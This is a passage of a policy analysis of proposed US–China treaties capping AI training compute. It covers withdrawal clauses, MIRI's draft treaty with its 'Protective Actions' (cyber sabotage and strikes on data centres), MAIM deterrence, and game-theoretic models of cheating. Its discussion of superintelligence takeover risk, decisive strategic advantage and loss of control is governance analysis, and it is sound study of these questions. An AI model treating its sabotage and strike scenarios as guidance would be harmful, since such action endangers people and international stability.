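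Finke leaves out a withdrawal clause partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers. That treaty is weak support because it let parties leave. Any of the five could end it on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the first possible date. Finke's appendix describes the treaty's exit clause but places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, although the treaty lasted less than 15 years.

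### Whether an expiry date invites preparation

Finke acknowledges that if companies expected the agreement to lapse on its expiry date, they could spend its last years preparing to train much larger models. They would also know exactly when to lobby their governments against renewal. He suggests that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover preparation for larger training runs, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

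A ceiling on training runs alone would not stop states from building up computing capacity before the agreement expires. In the fifth year, an American company could fill new data centres with a million H100-equivalents and use them to serve customers. The day after expiry, it could start a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the old ceiling, and finish it in about 29 days. Chinese officials would see the construction and have to decide whether to match it. Even if both governments wanted to renew, each might build as a precaution, and each could take the other's construction as evidence that the other meant to let the agreement lapse.

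The expiry date would also give a major state a way to leave that didn't require extraordinary events. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so the United States could refuse to extend it. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories might be enough to approve the move to the next phase, but the result would mean little unless the group included the United States and China.

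The NPT's rule was safer because a majority of the parties could decide at the 1995 conference to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. One unwilling state could not end the treaty by withholding its vote. A compute agreement could use the same rule to keep the fixed review without the automatic expiry. An unwilling major state could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly and wait out the notice period. Companies would also have less reason to prepare for the agreement to end on a particular day.

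### Exit and review in two other proposals

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It need only describe those events in its notice to the UN Secretary-General, so in practice the United States or China could leave whenever it was willing to give a reason in public.

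Under the treaty Miotti and Wasil propose, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty and its thresholds. A yearly meeting suits the technology better than a five-year one. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a training run at the ceiling after five years would achieve what had taken 32 times as much compute at the start. Miotti and Wasil expect such progress and intend the thresholds to fall over time. A future international agency could lift the prohibition if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and more capable AI safely. The yearly conference has no stated power to suspend or end the treaty, so a government that had lost confidence in the treaty could complain there but would still have to withdraw to be free of its obligations.

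*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would regulate training above a compute threshold instead of prohibiting it. AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test models, would set and revise the threshold and examine each model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause the work. A developer that satisfied the institutes could continue, so the treaty has less need for a date to relax its limits. The threshold could also change faster than a yearly conference allows. Scholefield and colleagues mention researchers who want revisions as often as every couple of months.

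The proposal includes no withdrawal clause, expiry date or review conference, although it states that the treaty would need both the United States and China. If the final text also lacked these provisions, Article 56 would govern withdrawal, and a government that rejected an institute's finding would have no clear way to leave. It might not need to leave, because the proposal makes each state responsible for pausing its own laboratories, so a government that disagreed could remain a party and let the training continue.

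## The case for making a departing state give up its chips

MIRI's draft treaty also has an exit clause, but a state that used it would first have to give up nearly all its AI chips and the machines for making them. The reasoning is that if a single superhuman AI system could kill everyone, the other parties can't let a government leave and build one.

There are two versions of the draft. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed in November 2025. The limits and exit terms are almost the same in both. The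 main difference is that the first sets up a large international agency, whereas the second leaves control with the United States and China.

### Why one failure would be too many

India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty is still credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. But they think even one such failure would be too many under an AI agreement, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war.

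If they are right, the usual argument for a right to leave is much weaker. An exit clause makes sense as insurance if a government mostly bears the consequences of its own mistakes. A government that left a compute agreement and then lost control of a superhuman system would have risked the lives of people everywhere. On this view, no state is entitled to decide for the rest of the world to build such a system, so no state can be entitled to leave in order to build one.

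The argument depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures don't measure the danger of one state's departure, because that state might never build such a system. If it had a one-in-five chance of building one, and the system had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, the departure would carry a 2 per cent risk of extinction, which no regulator would accept from a nuclear power station. But a government that thought superhuman AI was decades away, or fairly easy to control, would put the risk near zero and see the exit terms as confiscation.

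If the other parties let a departing state keep its chips in return for a promise not to train large models, it could break that promise within a day. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A major state could perhaps do it sooner, since its engineers would still know how to make chips, but the other parties would have years to respond.

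### What the limits would forbid

Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling in the earlier examples. Developers could use at most 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. They would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and submit the training code. Under the book draft, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency may give itself more time. The November report is stricter and requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be on site and approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore hold up a training run in Texas.

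These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, none of which has caused a catastrophe. They set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit after three years would produce capabilities that had required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

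Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s could operate only at a site that the state has declared and inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the examples here. At the slower rate, the chips would need 18 days and five years. States would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared sites, and would then have to update a register of them every 90 days.

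### From an accusation to an inspection

Suppose American satellites find an undeclared building in western China that gives off as much heat as a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Under the November report, the United States notifies China, the Executive Council and the head of the treaty's technical body. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain the building within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI adapted the procedure, allows up to ten days.

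If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the Council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The Council may hold closed technical sessions and tell the technical body to gather documents. If it orders an inspection, China must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the building and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. China and the United States must both approve the inspectors from lists prepared in advance. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

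Even if the Council decided at once, the inspectors might not enter until six days after the complaint. By then the chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. The procedure is too slow to keep a large secret data centre below the limit, but it might interrupt a run that needed months. It is still much faster than the three-month wait under general treaty law.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

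### When the draft allows force

Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them without the Council's permission against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence shows that the state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

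It would be hard to prove that a laboratory was aiming at superintelligence, so under both versions any training that exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build one. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could expose a state to Protective Actions, although the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took more than that and Scher and colleagues don't describe it as dangerous. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing over a slight excess, but the state taking action would be the first to judge whether it met that standard.

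The legal basis for using force is doubtful. Both versions rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so the parties couldn't create a new right to use force by agreeing to it. They might argue that each had consented in advance to action on its territory, but a departing state would reply that its consent ended when it left.

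Scher and colleagues accept that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They spell it out because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can limit when and how states use force.

### The terms of departure

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has no end date, but Article XV lets a party leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI systems. It must move all its chip clusters above the 16-chip limit and its advanced chipmaking equipment to an agency-approved site outside its territory, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

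The November report keeps these terms but has the technical body and members of the Executive Council oversee the removal. If China left, American officials could supervise the dismantling of Chinese data centres.

China would lose far more than the clusters in its AI laboratories, because the definition also covers every supercomputer and the data centres that run existing chatbots for customers. In return, it would be free of inspections and research limits, but would have little hardware left to use for AI. Hardly any government would leave on these terms, and Scher and colleagues intend this because they fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. They know of no earlier withdrawal clause that goes this far, and they admit that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, as North Korea's departure from the NPT showed.

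The terms also remove much of the reason to leave lawfully. China would lose its chips within a year if it gave notice, but would keep them if it repudiated the treaty and expelled the inspectors. It would risk Protective Actions either way, but only a state that kept its chips could train anything before the others acted. Secret training would be even more attractive if China thought it could avoid detection. MIRI's clause therefore provides little of the lawful alternative to cheating that supporters of exit clauses want.

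MIRI could answer that a refusal to hand over chips would be a useful warning, because everyone would know which state to worry about. The refusal would also be a breach, since the departing state remains a party until its notice expires. But if China or the United States refused, the other states would have to decide whether to take the chips by force.

The draft also includes measures to limit the hardware a state could leave with. In both versions, approval for transfers of chipmaking equipment depends partly on the risk that the recipient will withdraw. The November report lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them. Scher and colleagues mention, but don't require, switches that would let either great power permanently shut down the other's chips.

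### Who can change the treaty

The two versions give very different powers to the states that are party to the treaty:

| Question | Book draft | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Executive Council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| What does a challenge inspection need? | A majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
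| What does an amendment need? | Acceptance by every party, or no objection within 90 days if the Council recommends it | Consensus of the Council |
| How often do the parties review the treaty? | Every three years | Every three years |

Article XIV in *If Anyone Builds It* lets any party propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support it before the others formally consider it. Any single party can then block it. In the 42-member agreement imagined earlier, a country with no AI industry could prevent the United States and China from relaxing the basic rules. The November report would instead let those two countries rewrite the treaty for the other 40 members, which could only make recommendations.

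In both versions, the training limits can change without an amendment. The book draft lets the Council change them by majority vote, so eight of its 15 members could tighten the limits over American objections. In the November report, the United States and China can each veto a change. The head of the technical staff can also change the limits alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

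At the review conferences, the parties would assess whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, but the conferences would have no stated power to suspend or end it. Scher and colleagues say that three years between conferences may prove too long in a field that changes so fast. They intend the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is that researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI. Articles XIV and XV contain no such test, so a government that believed it had met the condition would still need its rival's agreement.

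Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause, the initial length Finke proposes, might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. A short agreement might expire before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely, whereas theirs can always end early if its leading members agree. That is a fair reason to avoid a fixed end date, but without one, a major state that changed its mind could have to keep to the ceiling unless it was willing to lose its chips or break the treaty.

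### When the accused sits on the council

Under the November report, China could use its seat on the Council to veto inspection of the building in western China. Inspectors would already be present at declared sites, so the veto matters most at undeclared ones, where a covert violation is most likely.

Findings of violation have the same problem. Article III of the November report requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and has no separate rule for findings. The draft does not define "proactive", so American lawyers could argue that a finding made in response to a complaint is reactive and needs only a majority. But while the Council has two members, a majority requires both votes. The United States could win only if the accused state had to abstain, which Article III does not require.

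A departing great power might have a veto as well. It would still be a party during the notice period, and Article III has no rule suspending its seat. Since the Council must approve where the chips go, the departing state could reject every destination. It would still have to disable any chips it didn't send away, but it is unclear who would make it do so.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China and that a small council can act quickly. Their design also relies less on the Council than its powers suggest, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered and each government runs its own intelligence effort. China could therefore block an official finding, but the United States could still learn of the breach. The system could work well in disputes with any of the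 other 40 states, provided the two powers agreed. In a dispute between the two, the United States would have to persuade China to admit inspectors or decide alone whether to act. If it did act, it could block a later finding that it had used too much force.

The book draft largely solves the voting problem. China would have one vote in 15 and, if every member voted, would need at least seven allies to stop an inspection. The accused state must still approve the inspectors, so it could probably cause some delay. But a great power might never accept the rule, because a majority that included its rivals could send inspectors into its military data centres.

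### Would a superpower sign?

When Barnett, Scher and colleagues (2025) announced the November report under the same title on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought the idea unrealistic if it depended on a coalition of great powers. The reader asked why a superpower would give a body authority it could never take back, and noted that the Soviet Union had not even accepted a plan after the Second World War for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons to a UN body. The reader added that an American president who favoured the treaty would have to persuade other politicians and business leaders to give up power for good, and they could accuse China of trying to slow the United States down.

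One of the researchers replied that he had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and not much confidence in the ones in the draft. He said the agreement assumes that at least some leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Refusing to sign or withdrawing would not look very attractive, he said, because members would get chips to run existing AI models, while states that stayed out would have no chips or would risk having the members disrupt their work.

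That is a good answer for a country that buys its chips abroad. It is much less convincing for the United States, and it will become less convincing for China as China builds its own supply. These two governments already have most of the benefits of membership. They would need to fear superintelligence enough to give up those benefits if they left, and Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither was concerned enough even to halt AI development.

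MIRI expects governments to work up to a treaty in steps. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles the second step. MIRI also points out that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. Such an incident could make both governments want a ceiling, but it might not make either trust the other to supervise the removal of its chips.

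### The danger of war

Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges discovered in 2010, the air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for force. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, and an attack by one on the other's data centres could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. The draft asks parties not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate, but a government under attack would be unlikely to heed this.

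The draft may even add to the fear of attack. Each party must register where its chip clusters are, and Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in a few places, partly because that would make them easier to disable. Chinese generals could reasonably see the register as a list of targets. If China planned to leave, it would have a strong reason to hide some chips before giving notice.

MIRI replies that states convinced of the danger might attack one another anyway, and that the treaty gives them inspections and deadlines to try first. This is plausible if both governments share MIRI's view of superintelligence, since each would then want to stop a dangerous training run on its own territory. The risk of war is greatest when they disagree. If Chinese leaders believed they could control the system they were building, an American strike would look to them like an attempt to keep China behind.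 On the rough figures used earlier, a strike with a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear war would be a reckless response to a departure with a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, unless extinction counts as several times worse than nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might not last as long as it is needed. They write that world leaders may end up weighing the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The exit terms make that choice harder for a state that has kept its promises. Suppose an American president believes that China has a secret project. If she gives notice of withdrawal, the United States must dismantle its data centres while the Chinese project continues. Without proof of a breach, she couldn't lawfully suspend the agreement either, so she would have to stay under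 the ceiling or break the treaty.

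## The case for relying on the threat to resume, and the case for signing nothing

MIRI's exit terms would work only if other states could make the United States or China hand over its chips. If they can't, a government has two simpler choices. It can sign an agreement while keeping its chips, so that it can resume development if the other side cheats, or it can refuse to sign.

### Restraint as a repeated game

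Game theorists describe the temptation to cheat as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the game to set out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. Here are their numbers applied to a compute ceiling, with the American payoff first in each cell:

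| | China keeps to the ceiling | China trains above it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to the ceiling** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States trains above it** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the two governments made this choice only once, both would train above the ceiling. By doing so, China would get 4 points instead of 3 if the United States complied, and 2 instead of 0 if it didn't. But an agreement lasts for years, so each government can comply on the condition that the other does. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, and each side complies until it detects a violation, then trains without limit permanently. If China cheats, it gains one point a month until the United States finds out and responds. After that, it loses one point a month, because it gets 2 from the race instead of the 3 it got when both sides complied.

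Governments value later benefits less than immediate ones, partly because the agreement might collapse for some other reason first. Let δ be the value today of one point next month. If the United States takes k months to detect the cheating and respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹ ≤ δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ + …

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the discounted loss from the race that follows. The condition simplifies to δᵏ ≥ ½. If δ is 0.9, restraint holds when the response comes within six months but fails at seven. If governments are more patient and δ is 0.95, the response can take up to 13 months.

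Aarne and Petrie (2025) rely on similar reasoning in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the chips had been used. They focus on detection because they assume that states can use some form of retaliation to deter any violation they can detect.

That assumption is easier to accept for a trade agreement than for this one. Racing for ever would hurt the United States as well as China, so after a few months both would want to restore the ceiling, and a Chinese government that expected this would fear the threat less. The punishment could instead last for a fixed period. With δ at 0.9, the United States would have to answer three months of hidden cheating with at least five months of racing. A government can remove a tariff when a dispute ends, but its laboratories would keep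 whatever they had learned during five months of racing.

The threat to resume development is also less believable if the governments signed because they feared losing control of AI. An American president who thought that racing might kill everyone would hardly want to race because China had cheated. The threat makes most sense between governments that mainly fear each other.

### When one side can win outright

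The calculation so far assumes that the victim can always respond. It might not be able to if the cheater first gained what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for world domination. China would then keep its 4 points a month, and the United States would stay at 0 because it would have no later round in which to retaliate.

Suppose there is a probability q that China's secret project reaches such a lead before the United States responds. After that point China can expect 4q + 2(1 − q) points a month, and the condition for restraint becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/(2 − 2q). With δ at 0.9, the time available shrinks quickly:

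| Chance of a decisive lead before the response | Slowest response that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 20 per cent | 4 months |
| 40 per cent | 1 month |
| 50 per cent or more | None |

At 50 per cent, a government gains by cheating, however patient it is. Faster detection shortens the period in which the cheater gains and leaves the project less time to reach a decisive lead. An agreement that allowed eight months of undetected training would fail even with q at zero, but one that exposed a secret run within a month could hold despite considerable fear of what the run might produce.

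These figures may make cheating look too attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. A rival might steal the finished model or attack the data centre, and a laboratory that rushed would be more likely to lose control of its system. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Cheating on a partner that complies then gains nothing, and a government would race only because it expected the other to. They admit that their arguments are not conclusive, and they intend only the order of their numbers to matter. But if both governments shared this view, the agreement would need to rely more on reassuring each that the other would not race than on threats.

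The threat to resume is also weaker when China makes it. China has about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. If the United States cheated, China would start the new race further behind than it is now and with far fewer chips. An American president might accept that race, so China would need another way to deter cheating.

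### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes how states could use sabotage to stop each other's AI projects. They expect powerful states to threaten to attack any rival project that seems about to make its owner dominant. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states would attack before a rival succeeds, and they would not have to survive a first strike to retaliate.

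In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the threatened state. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The estimates are only his own judgement, but they show that MAIM depends on several uncertain steps to restrain a state.

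Critics mainly doubt that states could tell when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out by AI systems with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that research becomes automated gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, and that the last stage might be over before anyone noticed. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack.

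Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This comparison makes MAIM look stronger than it is, because everyone can see that a power grid has failed, while AI research happens inside a company's computers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching this research from abroad is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

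Sabotage might also achieve too little. MIRI points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) argues that a state threatened with attack may as well continue its programme, since giving it up would be roughly as great a loss as being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would at least have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. For a compute agreement, a delay may be enough. If sabotage held back a secret project for six months, the state that had been cheated could use the time to resume its own development,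 a chance to respond that a decisive lead would have taken away.

The most serious objection is the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, which they think possible but uncertain, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. A government that misread its intelligence might then bomb a site where nothing forbidden was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, since they can't say whether an open race or a deterrence regime carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's point is a good reply to people who want to race but a poor one to people who want inspections, because inspectors could correct a false alarm before anyone fired.

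### Whether sabotage could replace a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In their account, the threat comes first and gives each state leverage to demand inspections from its rival. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and detecting it would require the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure.

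A treaty could break the circle by moving the line earlier. MIRI suggests setting it at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, long before AI systems take over research. A ceiling on training runs has a similar advantage, because 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier to define than a recursion and inspectors can count the chips needed to exceed it. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one. MIRI's draft treaty would explicitly authorise such attacks, whereas under MAIM the two governments would never have to agree on when force was lawful.

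Even as a last resort, MAIM requires each government to leave its data centres open to attack, which governments will dislike. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, but lower security would also help a third country or a criminal group to steal the models. Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would instead make the AI industry more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want resilience to deter conflict, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines it with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would make an attack less tempting in a crisis, but it would also protect a cheating state from attack.

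### The case in Washington against signing

American opponents of an agreement think the threat to resume would come too late, because the United States wouldn't know that China had cheated. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, drew a contrast with the Cold War in September 2026. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, and he warned against handing "the whole ball game to China", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Trump gave his reason for rejecting a slowdown that month as "whoever wins AI wins", as Hindustan Times reported. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", in a passage quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*

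The payoff table shows roughly how much distrust this position requires. Suppose the United States gets 2 points for racing. If it signs and complies, it gets 3 points if China also complies and 0 if China cheats and is never caught. Signing is then better only if the chance of such cheating is below one in three. Sacks evidently thinks the chance is higher. But if a race is worth only 1 point, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, the United States should sign unless the chance is above two in three. So two Americans who agree on how likely China is to cheat could still disagree about signing, because one thinks a race is much more dangerous.

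Sacks and Trump are right that the leader would give something up. Chinese laboratories could keep improving while American ones waited at the ceiling, and much of a seven-month lead would disappear. The best reply is that the United States would keep its chips under a ceiling on training. If it still had seven times China's computing power, it would enter any resumed race in a strong position, and China would know that before deciding to cheat. This reply gets weaker as China builds up its own supply of chips, so it supports signing an agreement soon more than signing one in ten years.

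Refusing to sign could also make the United States less safe, even though it was meant to protect the country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, it persuades its rival to race too. In 2025, they didn't think China was racing towards AGI. Sacks says China has "already rejected" a slowdown. If that is true, American restraint alone would change little, but we still wouldn't know what China would do if the United States offered to accept the same limit and inspectors.

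### Whether China could cheat more easily

The sceptics' best argument is that a Chinese violation would be easier to keep secret than an American one. An American company that broke the ceiling would have to rely on hundreds of employees not to tell a newspaper or Congress. A Chinese laboratory working for the state would have less to fear from the press or the legislature.

A critique of *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, suggests that Beijing itself might not know about every breach. The plan would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years and have independent national regulators license models above a certain size. The critique came out of a red-teaming exercise and looked for ways Chinese politics could make the plan fail. Chinese regulators face pressure from the central government, local government and industry, so they could overlook a small under-reported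 training run at first and a large one later. Local officials might shield a laboratory that brought growth and prestige to their region. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A laboratory could also avoid licensing by training several models below the size threshold and then merging them.

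The critic expected deliberate defection by the national government to be the biggest challenge, and thought it would become more tempting once China could make enough of its own advanced chips. *A Narrow Path* does not address this danger until a later phase, after the treaty system is in place. The critic would offer incentives from the start, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from any safe AGI.

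Inspection may still work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies, so Beijing can accept foreign inspectors when it sees a benefit. Chinese secrecy also gives the United States more to gain from inspections. Delaney expects security at American AI projects to be too weak to stop China from following their technical work. If he is right, China can already see a good deal of what American laboratories do, and Washington would learn more from inspections than Beijing would. That argument fails if inspectors can't find hidden sites, and whether they can is mostly a technical question.

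### Talks without limits

Some analysts who want cooperation also expect little from a treaty. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that formal agreement might be "near impossible", and that Trump and Xi needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. A column in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, reached a similar view after the September summit. It rated communication about incidents as the most feasible form of cooperation, because neither government wants an accident or a misattributed cyberattack to turn into a crisis.

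A hotline of this kind is worth having, but because neither side gives up anything by using it, it doesn't change the payoffs. People who favour talks alone would therefore need to explain how the two countries would get from a hotline to limits, if limits later prove necessary. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Hindustan Times before the summit that he was "not that optimistic" about going beyond a statement of principles, and that progress might take "some accident or crisis". If he is right, governments would have to design inspections in a hurry after such an event. Delaney recommends funding research on verification now, which a government could do without signing anything.

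### Why Beijing might refuse

China's public complaints concern American motives. It has accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reported. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September, Chinese state media described it as a ploy to hold China back. The suspicion came easily because he also wanted to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China and close its access to foreign data centres. To Beijing, a ceiling combined with those measures could look like a plan to keep China permanently behind.

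On its own, a ceiling would have the opposite effect, because it would most restrain the country that could train the largest models. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for looser chip controls in exchange for inspections. But American sceptics would object that every chip China obtained would also make it easier for China to resume development later.

The two governments may also disagree about how bad a race would be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week, says that Chinese leaders don't see AI as a threat to humanity's existence and worry more about a mass movement that could topple the Communist Party. Because Chinese companies have so little computing power, they think AI is a long way from improving itself beyond human control. A government that thinks this way would put the payoff from a race closer to 2 than to 1, and would want stronger guarantees before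 it gave anything up.

Beijing has a deeper reason for distrust. Delaney argues that China wouldn't believe an American promise to respect its sovereignty once the United States had a decisive lead, because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change and nobody could then enforce the promise. A later president could also abandon the promise, as Trump did with the Paris Agreement. Delaney considers whether American developers could build the promise into their AI systems, so that the systems refused to help overthrow a foreign government, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on its own power.

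The best reply to this distrust is that a compute agreement would let Chinese inspectors check, month by month, that the United States wasn't acquiring the lead, so it wouldn't have to rest on American promises about the future. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador in Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because of a growing need for cooperation. He was talking about dialogue, though, and inspectors in Texas would need Washington's consent as well as Beijing's.

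## Whether a violation can be seen and stopped when the state owns the hardware

Sabotage, the threat to resume development and MIRI's exit terms all depend on someone finding a violation in time. Inspectors could probably detect violations fairly well at data centres that a state has declared. A secret site run by the state is much harder to find, and if the other parties find it, they still have to make the state switch it off.

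### What each method of verification would show

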